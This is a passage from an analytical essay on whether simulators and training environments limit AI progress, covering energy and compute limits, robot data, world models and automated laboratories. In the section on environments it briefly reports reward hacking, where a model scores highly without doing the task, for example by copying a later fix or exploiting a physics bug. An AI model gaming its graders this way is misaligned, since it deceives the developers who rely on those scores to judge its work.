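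The forecasts of 24 and 42 years for the glass of water are unreliable because they assume growth that depends on energy, money and chips, which can't keep multiplying. Part of the faster growth rate also comes from training runs getting 1.4 times longer each year. If a run takes three months now, it would take about 800 years after 24 years of this trend.

Energy requirements rule out the projections more clearly. In March 2025, Colossus had a peak performance of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and required about 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improves by 1.34 times a year. Even if that continued for 42 years, simulating one second of the glass of water would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ joules, about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 30 years. After 24 years of improvement, it would take thousands of years of sunlight.

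The limits appear much sooner for a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year. At that rate, in about 12 years one site would need as much electricity as the world now generates. Hardware costs have grown 1.9-fold a year and reached $7 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, they would exceed the world's present annual economic output in about 15 years.

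A few more years of fast growth are more plausible. Pilz and colleagues project that a leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They think the chips and the money are obtainable and that electricity will probably be the main obstacle. Companies could respond by dividing the work among several sites. This would work well for thousands of separate robot simulations, which hardly need to communicate, but not for one large fluid simulation, because neighbouring parts of the grid exchange data at every step.

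Construction plans suggest that the largest AI data centres will grow more slowly than they have recently. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has grown 3.3-fold a year. It projects that this capacity will rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or about 2.2-fold a year. Companies may still announce larger sites, but they can't build many of them by 2028.

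Growth also depends on which calculations the new chips do well. If most of them resemble the B300, the computing power available to 64-bit simulators will grow much more slowly than any of these totals, so the right-hand column may be the best guide for those simulators.

### Engineers, measurements and robots

Running a simulation often takes less effort than the work around it. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the rocket team's simulation on El Capitan took relatively little computing time, and most of the effort went into debugging. Some faults in the hardware and system software appeared only when the whole machine was in use. The laboratory supported the project mainly to find such faults before moving El Capitan to classified work, so other researchers can't simply book the machine.

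For walking robots, engineers' time now matters more than GPU time, because the team has to correct the simulator and train again each time the policy fails on the real robot. If each correction takes an eight-hour working day, a 15-minute training run adds 3% to the cycle, so cutting the run to one minute would barely speed up development. Faster training would help more in the search for good settings, where engineers train dozens of policies before they try one on the robot.

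Data from real robots is expensive and slow to collect, and often requires special instruments. The amount needed depends on the claim being tested. The comparison of five policies in three simulators took 1,115 real trials, which a university group could manage. At two minutes per trial, that is 37 hours of robot time, and someone has to reset the scene. Confirming an accident rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 accident-free tasks, or about 42 days with one robot running continuously. A company with 50 robots could finish in a day, while a person with a gaming GPU may not own a robot.

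Simulating biology requires more than simulating robots. The minimal-cell team could build its model because other laboratories had already counted the proteins, sequenced the DNA and photographed the dividing cells of that organism. Even for such a well-studied cell, *The matter/life nexus in biological cells* (2024) described a model that follows the physical motion of the molecules in more detail as still "in its infancy". An AI company could rent enough chips to run a human cell model a million times, but it would first need the same kinds of measurements for a human cell, which is far larger and less completely understood. AI companies also buy software environments for training, which don't need such measurements because a program can be tested on the computer that runs it.

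## Whether good simulators can come before capable AI

Even an actor with enough chips and measurements could face a problem of order, because building the simulator may take the capable AI it was meant to train. The argument runs:

1. To become capable, an AI has to train in a rich world.
2. A rich world contains people, institutions and unsolved science as well as objects.
3. Only capable AI could simulate people, institutions and unsolved science.
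4. So a simulator good enough to train capable AI can't exist before capable AI does.

The conclusion follows only if "rich" means the same thing throughout the argument. A world with millions of different block puzzles is rich in variety but has no institutions, and an AI might still learn a lot there. The conclusion also depends on the rich world having to be a simulation, but an AI could learn from the real world or from records of it.

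Bits and Bobs' *The long pole of runaway AI is an accurate simulation* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that AI will quickly get better at whatever computers can simulate well and will struggle for longer with the rest. This is easier to defend because it is about how fast AI improves rather than what is possible.

### Easy paths and hard paths

*Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) sets out two hypotheses about which training worlds would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to what "capable AI" means here. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many different worlds would produce it in a large enough network. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, few would, and training in most worlds would produce only narrow skills.

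An environment can reward general intelligence without producing it. Training changes a network in small steps and favours whichever step improves the score most. A chess network usually gains more from learning to recognize another pattern of pieces than from getting slightly better at general reasoning, so it may become superhuman at chess without learning anything else.

Ngo thought hard paths were more likely, largely because of the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, and each time they got a program that could only play the game. Human evolution is weak evidence against this view, because observers exist only where evolution succeeded. Ngo listed features of our ancestors' lives that may have mattered, including large groups, teaching, cooked food, a flexible voice and dexterous fingers. Some would be hard to simulate. For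 example, hands are useful because they can turn almost any object into a tool, and few simulators allow that.

Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species has as many neurons as a human, with no added weight or energy use, and only its brain evolves for 100 million years. He expected most species to develop better versions of the skills they already use, but not advanced mathematics.

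In the comments on the post, a critic replied that a lack of environments was not holding AI back. The critic argued that Go had not been hard to solve because people lacked a program that implemented the rules, and that agents still struggled with Atari games that had been available for years. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had not gone through all its training text even once. Ngo answered that his claim was mainly about the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to do with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power.

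Part of that test has now happened. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest run with a published estimate by September 2025 used roughly 1,600 times as much. Companies used the extra computing first to train on more text, and then on mathematics and programming tasks that a program can grade. The critic was right about 2020, but companies now pay other firms to build such tasks, which somewhat supports Ngo's forecast.

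In the same discussion, Ngo conceded that GPT-3 was evidence against his view, since training on text prediction had produced more general abilities than training on any game had. He still thought it plausible that progress from training on text alone would level off before it produced good reasoning.

### What language models learned without a physical world

Since then, language models have become highly capable without a physical simulator. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 17 fields, all produced by one unreleased model with no physics engine involved. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese news report, each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode. Only some of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, and critics have questioned the release, so the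 number of sound new results may be lower than 722.

This is strong evidence that an AI can learn a large share of skilled intellectual work without a simulation of a rich world. Text already describes people, institutions and science, so a model can learn about a court from millions of judgments without anyone simulating a judge. The people who wrote that text did live in a rich world, but it was the real one, so nobody had to simulate it.

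Training on text also avoids an obstacle that evolution faced. A new word is useless to a speaker until somebody else understands it, so speakers and listeners had to develop together, whereas a language model learns from a language that already exists. After a commenter raised this point, Ngo accepted it and edited his post.

None of this shows that language models have physical skill. A recipe may include the instruction to pour slowly until the mug is nearly full, but not the angle of the wrist or the force of the grip. In *Any2Act*, GPT-6 Astra chooses the objects for a robot's practice scene, and MuJoCo computes the contacts. The hands that dropped a cube after one or two turns needed a better feel for contact, which more text wouldn't provide. The order-of-arrival argument therefore fails for much desk work, but it could still apply to work that depends on handling things.

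### The market for software environments

Language models practise in small simulated worlds called environments. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about how companies make and buy them. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program or a programming project with a bug. The model tries to create a table or fix the bug, and a grader, usually a program, scores the attempt.

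In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Higher fidelity costs more here too, but the extra money pays for programmers rather than computing.

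If Anthropic spent $1 billion on tasks alone, it would get between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so computing would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. A badly made task can therefore waste more money in computing than was spent on the task itself.

Quality is hard to maintain because the tasks have to suit the model. In a common method, the model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did differently. If all attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. For a pass rate p and n attempts, the chance of this is

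pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 2% of the time and makes 64 attempts, there is a 27% chance that every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that chance rises to 94%. This is why several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%. As the model improves, its easiest tasks stop being useful, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a programming task, for example, it might look up later versions of the project and copy the fix. Similarly, a simulated robot might exploit a bug in the physics. Finding such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

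Barber and Denain call environments a key bottleneck on current progress, and one founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks limited the firm's revenue. However, some of the interviewees sell environments and so have a reason to describe them as scarce. Companies also spend much less on environments than on computing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, nearly 20 times what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments, though OpenAI is the larger company. If money alone could remove the bottleneck, companies would probably spend a larger share of their money on environments. The scarce resource seems to be people who can write a demanding task and check that the grader is right.

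So a lack of training environments probably limits progress to some extent, but these interviews describe a shortage of environments for office and programming work. Nothing in the interviews suggests that AI companies are waiting for better physics simulators.

### Simple worlds with many tasks

Training in a simple physical world can also produce fairly general skills. In 2021, DeepMind described XLand, a game world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. A program generated the landscapes and the goals, such as standing near a purple cube or keeping an opponent away from it. The program favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent trained for 200 billion steps. The agents could then play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never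 practised.

DeepMind's adaptive agent followed in 2023. Its tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects that turn into a third when they touch, and it got several attempts at each task. It had to experiment, remember the results and use them on the next attempt. On unfamiliar tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

These results show that variety can partly replace realism, since little in XLand looks or behaves like a real kitchen, but not that training in such worlds leads to capable AI. An agent can learn there which objects combine, but it can't learn to read a contract, because nothing in its world rewards reading. Some observers expected XLand to start a series of advances like the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but the more general agents since then have come mostly from language models.

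People who propose raising AI inside sealed simulated worlds argue that an adequate world would need little compute compared with the AI living in it. They suggest that a multiplayer version of Minecraft may already be complex enough. The figures for the simulators described earlier allow a rough check of the compute claim. Suppose the AI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run, which is Cotra's estimate for a human brain and about the peak speed of one H100. The table treats all high-end chips as equal.

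| World for one agent, in real time | Computation for the world | Compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, by Sempere's estimate | 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 0.05% |
| BiGym 2.0, with small images | 0.17 to 0.25 of a chip | About 20% |
| DreamDojo, fast version | 0.9 of a chip | About 90% |
| Glass of stirred water, fully resolved | 1,440 chips | About 1,400 times |

Game worlds and most rigid objects take less compute to simulate than the AI takes to run. Twenty years of experience in Minecraft, for example, would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the world and 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the AI, before any learning. Generated video takes roughly as much compute as the AI, and accurately simulating a single glass of water takes more than a thousand times as much.

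Besides computation, an agent that grows up in such a world would need somebody to talk to. A thousand volunteers who each gave 80 hours could provide about nine years of conversation for one agent. They couldn't do the same for thousands of agents in parallel, because each agent would say different things and need different answers.

### People, institutions and unsolved science

A current language model could replace many of those volunteers. It can play a customer who changes her mind or a colleague who forgets to attach a file, and Barber and Denain report growing interest in environments with this kind of conversation. Simulating people in short exchanges therefore doesn't have to wait for more capable AI, though simulating an institution over several years more plausibly does. A simulated ministry would have to react sensibly to policies that no real ministry has tried, and there would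 be no record to check its reactions against.

A simulated society can also be made up of the agents being trained. In XLand, the other players learned at the same time, so the games got harder even though no player was capable at the start. But agents that learn only from each other may develop habits that no human shares, so an AI that has to work with people needs some data from people. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained an agent to play the board game Diplomacy entirely through games against itself, and found that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

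The premise is mistaken about unsolved science, because people can know the rules of a system without knowing their consequences. A Go program contains only the rules of Go, yet AlphaGo used such a program to find moves that surprised professional players. A simulator can likewise produce discoveries that its programmers didn't put there, as long as they know the underlying laws and have enough computing power for the calculation. Physicists still can't reliably predict which materials will be superconductors at high temperatures, although almost all of them expect the known equations of quantum mechanics to cover the effect. They lack a practical way to solve those equations for many strongly interacting electrons.

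Other questions depend on facts that nobody has measured. For example, whether a new drug damages the liver depends on thousands of reactions in the body, many of them unknown. Where the reactions are unknown, a simulator can only reflect its makers' assumptions. A more capable AI might suggest better experiments, but somebody would still have to carry them out before it could write the simulator.

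### Building simulators with the AI of the day

Simulators and AI can each improve in stages, but the order-of-arrival argument depends on both arriving all at once. Toolmakers improved lathes in stages, using each one to cut a slightly better screw for the next. The same argument would rule out accurate lathes, because an accurate lathe needs an accurate screw, and making that screw takes an accurate lathe.

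AI and simulators can improve together. Language models already write robot tasks and rewards. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that runs a difficult materials simulation from start to finish, so scientists can use the method without being experts in it. None of these systems had to be highly capable, and each makes it easier to produce training data for later ones.

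This process could still stall. Suppose the first round of better simulators improves the AI by one unit, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. The total improvement approaches

1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If r is 0.5, all the rounds together add only twice as much as the first round alone. If r is 0.9, they add ten times as much, and if r is 1 or more, the total has no limit in this simple model. Nobody has measured r, and it probably differs between fields. It should be high for software, where the computer can test every result, and lower for soft materials or medicine.

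The main danger is that errors pass from one round to the next, as they can from an engine to a world model trained on its videos. Toolmakers could check for errors by measuring each new screw against a standard, but simulator builders need fresh measurements of the real world in every round. A better language model doesn't speed up the physical processes being measured, such as the compression of a mattress. The gradual route therefore answers the claim that good simulators are impossible to build first, but progress may depend on how quickly these measurements can be made.

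### Whether a good enough world model would already be capable AI

The problem of order is more acute for world models. Suppose a company trained one that could predict any scene accurately, including scenes of people at work. A user could give it a video of a mathematician at a blackboard, about to prove an open conjecture. If the model continued the video with a valid proof, the user could copy the proof from the screen. The company would then have built capable AI before training any agent in the simulator.

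The history of ChatGPT gives this some support. A language model is a world model for text, since it learns to predict what people will write next. According to 机器之心, the first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already been offering to programmers for months as a text-completion tool. The team changed the format to a conversation and trained the model further on examples and human ratings. This took care, but much less work than building a new model, and most of the ability was already in the predictor.

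The argument against this is that predicting outcomes is different from choosing actions. The part of a chess program that applies the rules can compute the exact result of any move, but it can't choose one. Getting good actions from an accurate simulator requires a search through the possible ones. If a robot has 10 options at each of 50 steps in a second, that second of movement has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, so the search needs a policy that can already identify the few worth trying. Planning with a simulator works over short periods, as it did for the hand that turned a cube by comparing 256 sequences, but it becomes much harder when the goal is months away.

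A world model also doesn't have to predict everything. A model that simulates only objects, with other programs simulating people, could train a robot to cook even if the model couldn't prove a theorem. A model trained on recordings predicts what usually happens. Most videos of people trying to prove a famous conjecture end without a proof, so the most accurate prediction is probably that the attempt fails.

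Whether a good simulator can come before capable AI depends on what the simulated world contains. If it contains only matter, a very good world model could come well before capable AI, because it wouldn't have to simulate anything intelligent. If it has to contain competent scientists doing new science, the part that simulates them would already be capable AI, or very close to it. The simulator would then arrive together with capable AI, and nobody would need it to train the first one. Cosmos 3 uses the same network to predict video and to choose actions, which suggests that companies may not build the simulator and the AI separately.

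### Robots learning from reality

An AI doesn't need a good simulator first if it trains in the real world, which is already complete and always follows the correct physical laws. A billion control steps would take one robot 231 days, but 1,000 robots working in parallel would finish them in about five and a half hours. In 2018, a team at Google trained a grasping policy on 580,000 real attempts by seven robot arms, and it succeeded in 96% of attempts on unfamiliar objects.

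Grasping suits this method because a failed attempt usually does no damage and the robot can reset the task by dropping the object back in the bin. But a fleet couldn't learn to care for patients by trial and error. Companies could also collect data from robots they have already sold. But customers buy robots that are useful from the start, so companies would probably have to train the first version in simulation or on human demonstrations.

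### Laboratories as training environments

For scientific research, the real-world equivalent of a simulator is an automated laboratory. The clearest attempt to use one for training is Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on materials discovery at Google DeepMind. The company started with $300 million, and its main aim, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, is to discover a high-temperature superconductor. In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, a16z, one of the company's investors, writes that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment."

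The company's AI reads the literature, runs quantum simulations to find promising arrangements of atoms, and proposes a material. The laboratory mixes and heats powders to make it, measures the product and returns the result. In an interview that 机器之心 reports, Fedus argues that published papers can't replace these experiments. He says two groups may get different results from the same experiment, and papers leave out important details and almost never describe failures. An AI that learns only from papers about successes therefore has little chance to learn which recipes don't work.

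Measuring the product usually means X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ where

nλ = 2d sin θ, for a whole number n

The angles therefore show the spacing of the atoms and which crystals are present. But a powder is often a mixture, so several patterns overlap, and some crystals produce nearly identical patterns. In September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Neon, which interprets these patterns. It has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it further on data from its own laboratory. Periodic says that Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark, but so far no one else has reported the result. Headlines such as 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented it as a contest between 1,300 chips and 100,000.

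Reading diffraction patterns is far from finding a superconductor, but it is a sensible place to start, because a laboratory can't give a correct reward if it misidentifies what it made. In 2023, researchers reported that an automated laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new materials. Outside chemists re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

The venture firm a16z goes too far when it says that making a material shows "definitively" whether a prediction was right. If the furnace produces the wrong crystal, the predicted material may be unstable, or the recipe may have been too hot. Zitnik (2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, whereas checking a candidate in mathematics costs almost nothing.

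An AI trained only on a simulation's score would become good at inventing materials that nobody can produce. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test built by the company Discovered Materials, measures how well language models find new materials that insulate chips electrically but conduct heat well. All seven models tested found candidates that passed quantum simulations, and the best averaged four per run. Only GPT-5.6 Sol found a material with a plausible way of making it, and it found just one.

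The other constraint is how many experiments a laboratory can run. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company's laboratory can make and test more than 25 alloys a day. At 25 a day, a million experiments would take 110 years. If training needed 64 attempts at each task, as it does for some software tasks, each task would take two and a half days.

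Chemistry on a tiny scale is faster. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a project in which GPT-5.4 proposed a way to improve a reaction used in drug development, and an automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got higher yields in 11. The project needed so few rounds because the model already knew a lot of chemistry. But people wrote the prompts and approved every experiment, and GPT-5.4 used the laboratory for research, not training. At 64 attempts per task, 10,080 reactions would cover only 157 training tasks.

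More laboratories would help, since experiments can run in parallel. In the talk *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, Periodic researcher Agarwal (2026) names both intelligence and automated laboratories as limits on discovery. At Periodic, interpreting the data became the problem first, because even a small laboratory soon produced more than its scientists could absorb. The machines also need people to fix them, as the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) suggests. Some experiments stay slow however many laboratories there are. A year-long battery test or a five-year drug trial gives an AI one round of feedback in that time. A simulator can shorten the wait only after there are enough of those results to check it against.
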